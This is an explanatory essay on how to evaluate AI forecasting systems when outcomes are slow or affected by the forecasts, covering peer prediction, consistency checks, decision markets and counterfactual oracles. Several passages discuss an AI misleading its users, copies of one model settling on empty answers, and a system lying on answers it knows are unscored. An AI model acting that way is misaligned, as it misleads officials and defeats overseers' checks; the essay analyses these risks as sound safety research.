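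The second step uses forecasts of one to twelve months. Finnveden expects too little data at this range to train many such hidden rules. Developers can instead tell different copies of a system to reason in different ways, check that they do, see which ways produce better forecasts, and teach the system to reason in those ways. The check matters because a system can write out an argument from past frequencies but arrive at its forecast in some other way.

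Suppose that two ways of reasoning differ by 0.01 in average Brier score, and that the gap on a single question typically varies by about 0.1. Researchers would need about 800 independent questions for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A system can answer 800 questions in a day, but the results would arrive within a year for one-year questions and in the 2050s for thirty-year questions.

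Finnveden assumes that forecasts beyond a year will have no outcomes to train on, and that people will have to judge the system's reasoning instead. They can use shorter forecasts to learn which arguments deserve their approval. He wants these lessons to be ones a person can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, rather than a 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for unknown reasons.

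A rule of thumb in FutureSearch's questions is that large institutions almost never act on an announced plan within three months. If the chance of acting is 5% in each quarter, No is a good answer for the next three months, but the chance of acting within ten years is 87%. A person who reads the rule can see that it is about delay and stop using it for long periods. But if the system has only absorbed a tendency to answer No, nobody may notice that it is applying that tendency to questions about 2056.

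Finnveden also proposes that a team in this laboratory make an AI system as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people who take its advice notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, he thinks we should assume that a scheming AI could mislead people about long-range questions too.

### Whether a year resembles thirty

The proposal assumes that reasoning which works for forecasts one year ahead also works for forecasts thirty years ahead. There is a reasonable case for this. Tetlock and colleagues report an argument from defenders of long-range forecasting that giving short-term skill no weight requires certainty that some abrupt break has made the past useless as a guide. The nuclear specialists were also more accurate at every range because they knew which governments had a weapons program and which felt threatened.

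Sempere points out that forecasters who are scored on short questions may learn that things change more slowly than people think. This habit is useful for forecasts six months ahead but may mislead them over thirty years. Forecasters may not know the source of this intuition, so they can't easily tell when to drop it. He also suspects that today's forecasters have adapted to a period of comparatively slow technological change. The superforecasters' low probabilities for AI progress are consistent with this worry, but one subject can't confirm it.

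Tetlock and colleagues also raise the possibility that the best forecasters at five years might not be the best at fifty. In their data, the nuclear specialists came closest to the arithmetic that turns a yearly risk into a 25-year risk, as in the factory example. That arithmetic is right only while the yearly risk stays the same. If wars or secessions suddenly became more common, the forecasters who had followed it most closely could be the most surprised.

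Being able to read the lessons an AI has drawn from short-term forecasts gives people some protection against applying them too far ahead, but not enough. People can see that a rule about institutional delay stops holding over longer periods. It is much harder to see whether the same is true of "trust arguments from analogy", since analogies may work for one-year forecasts only because the world next year resembles the world today.

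### Models that have read only old text

Researchers could directly test the assumption that short-term accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts if they had a forecaster with no information about the last few decades. Predictions people made long ago are a poor substitute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, notes that many are too imprecise to score, and that governments may have stopped collecting the figures needed to check others. Finnveden proposes training a capable language model only on text from before a given date, perhaps 3, 30 or even 300 years ago, and asking it precise questions about what came next.

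Backtests can check a model's forecasts against events that happened after its training data ended. They reach only months ahead, and even at that range they are difficult to run because information about the outcomes can leak to the model.

A longer version needs a reliable date for every document. Forethought lists some ways to get one, such as checking whether a web page appears in an old copy of the internet. Dating a new page too early can expose the model to events after its cutoff, while dating an old page too late only gives it slightly less to read. Developers could also train a model on all its text in date order and save a copy at each year, which would produce many forecasters from a single run. But they would have to commit to that order before an expensive run began, without knowing whether it would make the finished model worse. There may be too little text from before 1900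 to train a model of that period. Current models could write more, but they were trained on later history, and some of it could slip into what they write.

Researchers could put Tetlock's questions to a model trained only on text from 1997 or earlier and compare its answers with those of the 34 people who answered them that year. They could also have the model use several reasoning methods, rank the methods by the accuracy of their forecasts for 1998, and check whether the ranking held for 2022. If the methods that did best after one year were no better than the others after 25, Finnveden's approach would favor the wrong methods for long-range forecasts.

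The test has weaknesses even if nothing leaks. People writing the questions today know which events turned out to matter. A model may also forecast badly simply because it was trained on less text, so researchers would need to compare it with one trained on an equally small amount of recent text. Researchers could train models on text ending at each decade from 1900 to 1990 and ask each model thousands of questions about the following thirty years. But only about four of those periods fit without overlapping, so the results would be weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests.

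## Scoring a forecast before its outcome is known

Tests on old text require large training runs, and the ministry has to decide about the vaccine this week. Several methods can score a forecast before its outcome is known. Most compare a forecaster's answer with those of other forecasters, and one checks whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other.

### Predicting another team's forecast

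*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters into two teams that can't talk to each other. Each forecaster's prize shrinks with the square of the gap between her forecast and the other team's median. If the other team's median for the bird flu question is 6%, a forecast of 10% reduces her prize by four times as much as a forecast of 4%. If she expects the other team to be capable and to work hard, her best guess at its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

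To test the idea, researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast Covid cases, the weather, share prices and other quantities for the end of the month. One group heard that the five most accurate people would each win $100, and a second heard that the prizes would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes went to people drawn at random. Errors were scaled so that the control group's mean was zero and one unit was a standard deviation, and lower is better. The median error was −0.53 for people judged against the outcomes, −0.52 for those judged against the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave around their estimates, people judged against the outcomes did slightly better than those judged against the panel (−0.61 against −0.51).

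So people forecast about as well when they are scored against a strong panel instead of the outcome. This panel was strong, since the superforecasters scored −0.87 on the first measure. But every question resolved within four weeks, so the experiment can't show that any panel is strong 25 years ahead.

In a second study, done in the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted US Covid deaths and estimated how many lives various policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.83), but their pooled forecast of 280,000 deaths in 2020 was far too low, as about 379,000 people died. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs.

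*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends paying forecasters to predict a panel's forecasts for long-range scenarios, where the choice of panel matters most. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about this century's risks, although they had been about equally accurate over three years. A forecaster paid to predict the superforecasters would therefore give a different answer from one paid to predict the experts, and both could earn the full prize.

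Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore evidence that the other team probably lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all fifty miss it is 0.5%. But fifty copies of one AI model using the same search tool don't have independent chances. If they always find the same articles, the chance that all fifty miss the obscure one is 90%.

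### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Paying people to agree can also reward them for doing no work. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and offering a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and an uninformative one if the answers carry no information.

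The proposed remedy is to include at least one person who always does the careful work and to make sure the others know it. If Anna will say 500 million whatever happens, Bob and Charlie can win only by working out the same figure.

This remedy may be harder to apply to AI systems. Copies of one model can settle on an easy answer without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. People, or a system trained only on real outcomes, would have to fill Anna's role.

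### Rewarding informative agreement

Another weakness of paying for a match is that it favors the answer people expect to be common. Suppose two laboratories each run one test on the bird flu strain, and each test has a 20% chance of being alarming. If one laboratory's result is alarming, the other's is too 40% of the time. If the first is reassuring, the other is alarming only 15% of the time. If a laboratory is paid for matching the other and gets an alarming result, it can expect to earn more by reporting a reassuring one, because that matches 60% of the time instead of 40%.

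Peer prediction, which Miller and co-authors introduced in 2005, removes this incentive by treating each laboratory's report as a forecast of the other's. An "alarming" report counts as a 40% forecast that the other laboratory will also say "alarming", and a "reassuring" report counts as a 15% forecast. The organizer then scores these forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, where lower is better. A laboratory that saw an alarming result expects a score of 0.24 if it says so and 0.30 if it doesn't. One that saw a reassuring result expects 0.13 if it is honest and 0.19 if it lies. Each laboratory does better by telling the truth, provided that the other does too.

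However, if both always say "reassuring", each scores 0.0225. Lower scores are better, so this uninformative answer does much better than honest reporting, which scores 0.15 on average.

The organizer can use many similar questions so that the laboratories earn nothing by always giving the same report. Their reward is how often their reports agree about the same strain minus how often they agree about different strains. If both always say "reassuring", the two rates are equal and they earn nothing. If both are honest, they agree 76% of the time about the same strain and 68% of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.08.

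The organizer in the first version also has to know the 40% and the 15% in advance. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking every respondent for her own answer and her prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, so an answer scores high if it turns out more common than people predicted. Respondents earn a separate score for predicting the shares accurately.

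Suppose that either 10% or 40% of epidemiologists are privately worried about the strain, and that each epidemiologist considers the two figures equally likely before taking her own view into account. One who is worried treats her worry as evidence and now thinks there is an 80% chance that the figure is 40%, so she expects 34% of her colleagues to be worried. One who isn't worried expects 22%. If 40% are worried, the average prediction is only about 26%, so the answer "worried" is surprisingly common and scores 0.42. If 10% are worried, it scores −0.83. The worried epidemiologist therefore expects to score 0.17 if she admits her worry and −0.12 if she hides it, although she believes she is in the minority. A colleague who isn't worried also expects a higher score for saying so.

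According to Karger and colleagues, *Validating Bayesian truth serum* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. But the epidemiologist can be honest and still be wrong. Prelec's group has also used the same information to look for the right answer, with what Scientific American's *Hive Mind* calls the "surprisingly popular" method. If 60% of respondents say the strain won't spread but people predicted that 75% would say so, the method chooses "it will spread". This works when the minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Confidence ratings often fail to identify such a minority, because people can be just as confident when they are wrong.

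If a ministry asked a thousand copies of one model instead of a thousand epidemiologists, no copy would have private knowledge. If each copy correctly predicted the others' answers, every answer would be exactly as common as predicted and would score zero.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and reports that it resists deception.

Peer prediction relies on the intuition that truthful answers are more useful for predicting what others will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* takes this intuition from earlier research, but it fails when the others share the same false belief.

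### Markets that pay out on a late forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that can pay forecasters even if the outcome is never known. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see every earlier forecast before making their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last. The organizer treats the last forecast as the truth and pays each earlier forecaster for improving on the previous forecast.

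Suppose the forecast stands at 10% and a forecaster lowers it to 4%. If the final forecast is 5%, her score is 0.05 × ln(4/10) + 0.95 × ln(96/90), or about 0.016. If the final forecast is 12%, her score for the same change is −0.053.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because a forecaster who knew that the next person's answer would set her payment could try to mislead that person. She would also have a reason to exaggerate, because under the logarithmic rule two people who agree on 99% each score −0.06, while two who agree on 60% each score −0.67. If enough later forecasters bring their own evidence, it outweighs anything she made up. With a 4% chance of closing after each forecast, the market averages 25 forecasts. If the last five forecasters get the flat fee, each forecaster has about an 18% chance of being among them.

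There is still an uninformative equilibrium in which everyone repeats the first forecast. But a repeated forecast earns nothing because it doesn't improve on the one before it, so forecasters expect to do better when everyone reports honestly.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if, among other things, the forecasters are fully rational and their evidence is independent given the outcome. Fifty copies of one model that have read the same articles would break the independence condition. The later copies would add nothing that could correct an earlier one, so the final forecast would be the model's opinion.

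Srinivasan and colleagues did not run an experiment but call for one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, is skeptical of self-resolving markets. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. Researchers settled that market on its final prices because the replications took too long. The review notes that the market's accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets.

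### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

The remaining method needs only one forecaster. Suppose the ministry's system puts the chance of sustained spread at 4% and, when asked separately, puts the chance of no sustained spread at 90%. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 94%. Someone who could buy a bet that pays $1 on each outcome at those prices would pay 94 cents in total and be certain to collect $1.

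*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores a forecaster by the size of the profit a bettor could guarantee. The bettor moves the forecaster's probabilities and, for each one, earns the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of whatever happens. In the example, the system has in effect given the chance of spread as both 4% and 10%. The bettor does best by moving both to about 6.4%, which earns 0.0145 whether or not the virus spreads. A six-point gap around 50% would earn only about a quarter as much, so the score is more sensitive at low probabilities, where the ministry needs it to be. The paper counts a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the profit from a forecaster who gives two opposite outcomes 50% and 60%.

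They apply ten such checks. One compares the chances the system gives to A, to B if A happens, and to both happening. If the system gives the virus a 40% chance of reaching the country and a 20% chance of spreading once there, it should give an 8% chance to both.

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. They measured the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. When inconsistency was measured by the guaranteed profit over all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions that software had written from news articles. When it was measured by the check on A and B, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. Scores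 on a standard test of general knowledge had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

The 0.92 correlation probably overstates how well the method works, because it comes from the best of ten checks on a small group of models. Several other checks had correlations near or below zero on the news questions, including the simplest one, which compares forecasts for an event and its opposite (−0.36). A forecaster that always answers 50% passes that check but fails the one on A and B, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may partly explain why the check on A and B was more informative.

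Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. They asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with those a bettor would have moved them to. The model became more consistent on the checks they had used, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. The correlation therefore seems to exist because more capable models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. A developer who trained a system to pass the checks could break that link, and the ministry's score would then no longer be evidence of accuracy.

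### Models that make the same mistakes

All the methods that compare forecasters depend on the forecasters having different information or making different mistakes. The programs that separate teams wrote for the same task did not fully meet this condition, because they tended to fail on the same inputs.

Language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The rate was 60% on a leaderboard of 71 models, against 33% expected by chance, and 42% on another of 349 models, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others by its own answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes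 as correct. A panel of AI systems used in place of the outcome to score a forecast would have the same bias.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

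These are exam questions, and shared errors are harder to measure in forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Taken at face value, that correlation makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, but part of it arises because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who picked numbers at random around 50%, typically 20 points away, would have errors with a correlation of 0.86 if half the events happened. Better evidence of shared errors is that all three models overstated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. The models are also older, and Spiro suspects that some were trained on data that included outcomes.

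*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts directly. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model trained by the forecasting company Mantic differed more from the others. Similar forecasts don't necessarily mean shared errors, since good forecasters also resemble each other. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at Mantic, then searched for the best combination of five forecasts. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, although Grok 4 was only third-best on its own. The paper gives no margins of error, so the ranking of these losses is more reliable than their sizes.

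The model that added most to the team was one whose forecasts differed from the others'. Reciprocal scoring would discourage such differences by rewarding the model for predicting the others' median.

### Adding these scores to a record

Consistency checks can provide evidence about the ministry's own question, which a track record doesn't. Officials can ask for the chance that the virus reaches the country, the chance that it spreads if it does, and the chance of both, each in a separate conversation so that the system can't adjust one answer to fit another. If it gives 40%, 20% and 4%, officials learn within minutes that at least one answer is wrong, because the first two imply 8%. A pass is much less informative than a failure, because answers of 4%, 20% and 0.8% are consistent even if the first should have been 40%.

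Disagreement between forecasters who draw on different evidence can also be a warning. If an epidemiologist with laboratory results gives a probability of 15% and the AI system gives 4%, the ministry has a reason to check what evidence is behind each forecast. A second language model that also gives 4% is much weaker support than it appears. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that duplicates the rest. It also reports that discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups made up of copies of one model.

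These methods can't replace outcomes, because only outcomes can show whether high scores go with accuracy. Panels for reciprocal scoring are chosen for their record on resolved questions, so a ministry that relies on a panel has to examine that record as closely as it would the AI system's. Consistency scores also need evidence from resolved questions, and so far that evidence covers only questions that resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Developers who save their systems' answers now will be able to see whether the more consistent systems were also more accurate over several years.

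## Forecasts that change the decision or the outcome

The fifth premise, that using a forecast does not change the outcome, is weakest for the questions people most want to act on. Once the ministry acts on a forecast, the outcome may no longer show whether the forecast was accurate.

### The option nobody tried

Suppose the ministry can afford only one of two vaccines. It asks the system how likely each is to work against the new strain and buys the one with the higher forecast. Nobody learns whether the other would have worked, so half of the system's forecasts can never be checked.

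Scoring only the forecast for the option that was chosen leaves a gap in the record and can also reward false forecasts. Suppose a system's best estimates are that vaccine A has a 60% chance of working and vaccine B has a 5% chance. If it reports both, the ministry buys A, and the system's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it reports 0% for A instead, the ministry buys B, and the expected score improves to 0.0475, because B's almost certain failure is easier to predict than A's result.

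Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on how each option would turn out, and the organizer uses the prices to choose one and cancels the bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader knows that the wind forecast is right but that solar's chance is really one-third. Traders earn points for improving on the previous forecast for the chosen option. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar, the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

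Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can make honesty the best policy for every trader only if every option has some chance of being the company's choice, whatever the forecasts. To see why, imagine two traders who disagree only about an option that the company will certainly reject. Every report earns them the same expected score, so the same report is best for both, and it can't be honest for both. (Othman and Sandholm had already shown in 2010 that a rule with no randomness fails for a single forecaster.)

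Any nonzero chance is enough if the organizer divides each score by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose the ministry buys the vaccine with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other vaccine 1% of the time. It then multiplies scores for the first vaccine by 1/0.99 and scores for the second by 100. The table shows the system's expected score, where lower is better.

| Ministry's method | Honest report (A 60%, B 5%) | Misreport (A 0%, B 5%) |
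|---|---|---|
| Always buys the favorite | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Tries the other 1% of the time, unweighted scores | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Tries the other 1% of the time, weighted scores | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Randomness alone changes almost nothing. With the weights, the system's expected score is the same as if the forecasts for both vaccines always resolved, so misreporting no longer improves it.

The drawback is a very noisy record. For the honest system, the standard deviation of the weighted score is about 2.0 per decision, compared with 0.22 if the ministry could observe both vaccines, so the ministry would need about 84 times as many decisions to measure the system's accuracy equally well. Across a hundred decisions like this one, the scores usually add up to about 24, but a single success by a disfavored vaccine adds 90. At twenty decisions a year, the ministry would try a disfavored option about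 once every five years.

The ministry must also be willing to buy a vaccine it expects to fail. In the example, this lowers the chance of getting a working vaccine by only about half a percentage point on average, but one time in a hundred the ministry gives up a 60% chance for a 5% chance. Few ministers could defend that during an outbreak. If the system's developers expect the ministry to back out, the incentive disappears.

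Chen and colleagues allow the organizer to set the probability of choosing each option after seeing the forecasts, which reduces the expected loss from choosing at random. If the forecasts are 52% and 50%, the ministry can toss a coin, losing one percentage point on average and never having to give a result a weight above 2. That would build a useful record on close decisions, but not on whether to leave a country unvaccinated against a dangerous strain.

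Competition between forecasters may make the lottery unnecessary. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies forecasters whose scores add up to zero, so one gains what the others lose. Suppose the ministry acts on the most optimistic forecast for each vaccine. If one system reports 0% for vaccine A and a rival honestly reports 60%, the ministry buys A, and the first system scores 0.36 worse than its rival on average. This protects the ministry's choice more than the accuracy of the forecasts, since those for the rejected option can still be inaccurate. Competition also wouldn't help between two copies of one model, which would make the same mistake and tie.

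If a system learned to forecast on questions it couldn't influence, the ministry's use of its forecasts makes its track record less informative but doesn't make the forecasts worse. Its forecast for the rejected vaccine may be excellent, but nobody will find out. If developers train the system on the outcomes of the ministry's choices, however, the training can push its forecasts towards whatever makes the ministry choose options with predictable outcomes.

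### When the decision is a symptom

A forecast can also be accurate and still mislead the ministry about what its decision would do. In Scott Alexander's example on Astral Codex Ten, the Democratic Party is choosing between two presidential candidates, Gavin Newsom and the socialist Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. An AI might reason that the party would nominate a socialist only during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans. It could then give her a 90% chance of winning if nominated and him 50%, even though he would do better than she would in any given economy.

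Forecasts about a vaccine order can be just as misleading. Suppose that ordering vaccine halves the chance of sustained spread, and that the ministry orders only after an alarming laboratory result, which happens for one strain in ten. Without vaccine, strains with an alarming result have a 22% chance of spreading and the rest have a 2% chance. A system that hasn't seen the laboratory result should put the chance at 11% if the ministry orders and 2% if it doesn't, because an order means the result was alarming. Someone who read these forecasts as advice would conclude that ordering vaccine makes sustained spread more than five times as likely.

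Statisticians write the system's forecast as P(outbreak | order), the chance of an outbreak given that an order happens. The ministry needs P(outbreak | do(order)), the chance of an outbreak if it places an order regardless of what would normally lead it to do so. Averaged over all strains, placing an order lowers the chance of an outbreak from 4% to 2%.

Choosing between the two by track record would favor the wrong one. The forecasts of 11% and 2% are perfectly calibrated. A system that gave the causal answers, 2% and 4%, would have a worse Brier score, because it would be nine points too low whenever the ministry ordered and two points too high whenever it didn't.

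FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports a forecast by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 of whether AI would cause an event that does more than $1 billion in damage. The model put the chance at 62% if the United States passed a law in 2026 pausing the training of frontier AI, and at 8% if it didn't. It gave such a law only a 1.5% chance, and its explanation was that Congress would pass one only after some great shock. The forecast makes sense as a correlation, but a legislator who read only the 62% and the 8% could conclude that a pause causes disasters.

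FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its system to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. It restricts this to cases with a single decision-maker who supplies the background, decides soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Alexander likewise thinks people can simply ask an AI for the causal answer, even though nobody could grade it afterwards. This may well work, since language models can explain the difference between correlation and cause. But the track record FutureSearch cites belongs to its ordinary forecaster. FutureSearch judges the causal version by the quality of its reasoning, so a grant-maker who uses that version is relying on the reasoning rather than on a track record.

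### The dispute over decision markets

In 2025 the same problem started an argument about futarchy, Hanson's proposal that governments adopt whichever policies decision markets favor. In *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objected that the prices give conditional probabilities, not causal ones, and that letting the market make the decision doesn't help.

In Dynomight's main example, traders bet on two coins, and the organizer flips whichever has the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. If traders might learn which before the market closes, B is the better bet. Someone who pays 90 cents for a contract on B that pays $1 on heads gains 10 cents if B always lands heads. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organizer flips A instead, and the trader gets the 90 cents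 back.

That argument does not depend on the 59%. If the truth about B were sure to be revealed in time, 90 cents would be a good price even if B had only a 10% chance of being the heads coin. An organizer who lost patience and chose by the early prices would then have a 10% chance of heads instead of a 60% chance.

Someone later ran a version of this market in which the organizer revealed coin B's nature a day before closing, and traders did bid B far above A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that such prices are badly biased, even just before the decision if its timing is random. He attributed the bias to new information arriving after traders set prices but before someone decides. His solution is to let insiders trade, announce the moment of decision and base the decision on the prices at that moment. Where the timing is uncertain, the market can include "wait" as a third option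 at each step. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, he also suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market can create this bias by itself. Its example is a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly harm the country. If traders think a market would approve such a waste only in good times, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy. Bets that pay out only if the bull goes ahead are then worth more, so the market approves it, and a trader who priced in only the harm would lose money.

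Occasional coin tosses barely weaken that signal. If the market approves the bull 90% of the time when the economy is strong, deciding 5% of cases by coin toss lowers that figure to 88%. Prices would show causal effects only if traders bet solely on the randomly decided cases, and then most bets would never pay out. By the essay's calculation, if one case in a hundred is settled this way and officials follow the highest price in 80% of the others, a company seeking a contract could stake about 158 times the contract's value on distorting the price and still expect to profit.

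The bronze bull example is a good objection to governing by market, but it matters less for a ministry with one AI forecaster. An AI system has no money tied up in bets, so it loses nothing by forecasting cases that rarely settle, and there are no traders guessing what approval would signal. The ministry can also follow Hanson's advice about the order of events by giving the system the laboratory result, asking for both forecasts and deciding at once. After an alarming result, the system should forecast 11% with an order and 22% without one.

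But if the ministry always orders after an alarming result, its records will contain no alarming case without an order, and nobody can check the 22%. Such cases would arise only if the decision were partly random, which requires the decision-maker to cooperate. One commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* gives the example of someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued him, but who can't make Apple decide at random.

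Observers sometimes try to estimate a causal effect from ordinary market prices instead. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) uses the odds that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate, would drop out of his race. When those odds moved, so did his party's odds of winning. From this the post estimates that his candidacy lowered the party's chance of winning by about ten percentage points. Suppose news raised the chance of his leaving by thirty points and the party's chance of winning by three. Dividing three by thirty gives the ten-point estimate. But if the same news separately hurt the party by one point, his leaving would account for a four-point gain, and the real effect would be about thirteen points. The post acknowledges that its method assumes no such separate effect.

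### Forecasts that come true or fail because people heard them

Besides influencing which option people choose, a forecast can change the event it describes. Juan Perdomo and co-authors named this effect performative prediction in 2020. The simplest case is a warning that people act on. Suppose a strain has a 40% chance of spreading if the ministry does nothing and a 10% chance if it orders vaccine. If the system forecasts 40% and the ministry responds by ordering vaccine, the strain usually won't spread.

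Ten such warnings will be followed by about one outbreak instead of four. The system will appear to exaggerate risks fourfold, and its expected Brier score will be 0.18. A rival that forecast 10% on the same ten questions would get a better score, 0.09, although the ministry would have been much worse off relying on it. The warnings were right about the danger, so it is the track record that is misleading. The forecasts themselves will get worse if developers try to correct the system by lowering its warnings.

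There may be no forecast that correctly accounts for its own effect. If the ministry acts whenever the forecast is at least 20%, a forecast below 20% leads to a 40% chance of spread and a forecast of 20% or above leads to a 10% chance, so no forecast the system could announce would match the resulting chance.

If the ministry responds gradually, there is a forecast that comes true. Suppose the chance of spread falls by 0.6 points for every point in the forecast, because a higher forecast leads to a larger order. The chance is then 40% − 0.6 × forecast, so a forecast of 25% comes true. This value is called a fixed point. If a system starts at 40% and is updated each year to match the previous year's frequency, its forecast would go to 16%, then 30%, 22% and 27%, settling towards 25%. If the ministry reacted twice as strongly, the forecast would swing between 40% and zero forever.

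Perdomo and co-authors call a forecaster stable if it is the best one for the outcomes its own forecasts produce, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They distinguish it from the forecaster that scores best when its influence on outcomes is also counted. In the example, a forecast of 25% is stable and scores 0.188. A forecast of 32% scores better, at 0.177, even though the true chance is then 21%, because the larger order makes the outcome easier to predict.

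Even the accurate 25% forecast could lead an official to underestimate the danger of doing nothing. It is the chance of spread when the ministry responds in its usual way, and without a response the chance is 40%.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if depositors stay calm. If a trusted system puts the chance above 50%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. A published forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be accurate. The 10% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and the 99% forecast about 0.01, and lower is better, so the scoring rule favors the forecast that causes the run. The system's record would be excellent even though publishing its forecast caused the harm. Training alone could lead a system to make such forecasts, even if it had no interest in the bank.

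The ministry could record whether anyone acted on each forecast and score only those that nobody acted on, so that heeded warnings don't count as false alarms. But if the ministry acts on every forecast of 20% or more, it will score only forecasts below 20%, which leaves out the warnings it would most like to check.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to remove this feedback for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Each answer has a small random chance of being sealed. Nobody reads a sealed answer, and a machine scores it once the outcome is known. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system receives no score. This design, called the counterfactual oracle, therefore rewards the system only for accurately predicting what happens when nobody has read its answer.

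In the heeded-warning example, the best forecast is now 40%, because a sealed forecast can't prompt an order. In the bank example, the best forecast is 10%, and the alarming forecast no longer earns a better score. The scores don't need to be weighted, because the chance of sealing a forecast doesn't depend on the probability it gives.

Only the sealed forecasts can be scored, so if one answer in a hundred is sealed, 300 scored forecasts require 30,000 questions. The ministry must also do without the sealed answers, even on urgent questions, and make sure it doesn't get similar forecasts another way. If it reads an answer from a second copy of the same model, that answer can affect the outcome the sealed copy is predicting.

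The system gets no reward for the answers people read, so their honesty depends on it giving the same answer whether or not that answer is sealed. If it could tell whether an answer was sealed, it could be accurate on the scored ones and say anything on the rest.

The ministry may also misunderstand which world the answers describe. Suppose a strain has an 8% chance of spreading without vaccine and a 4% chance with it, and the ministry would have ordered vaccine anyway on its epidemiologist's advice. The oracle correctly predicts 4%, because its forecast is for the world where nobody reads its answer and the order goes ahead. If an official reads 4%, decides the risk is too small to justify the cost and cancels the order, the chance rises to 8%.

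## Forecasters with a stake in the answer

The fifth premise also requires the system to be honest. A system might give the ministry a number it doesn't believe because it, or its owner, prefers one decision to another. It could stay calibrated while doing this by giving strong and weak cases the same probability, but that takes many questions. One false answer at the right moment may be enough to change the decision, and a good record makes that answer more persuasive.

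### Two systems with the same record

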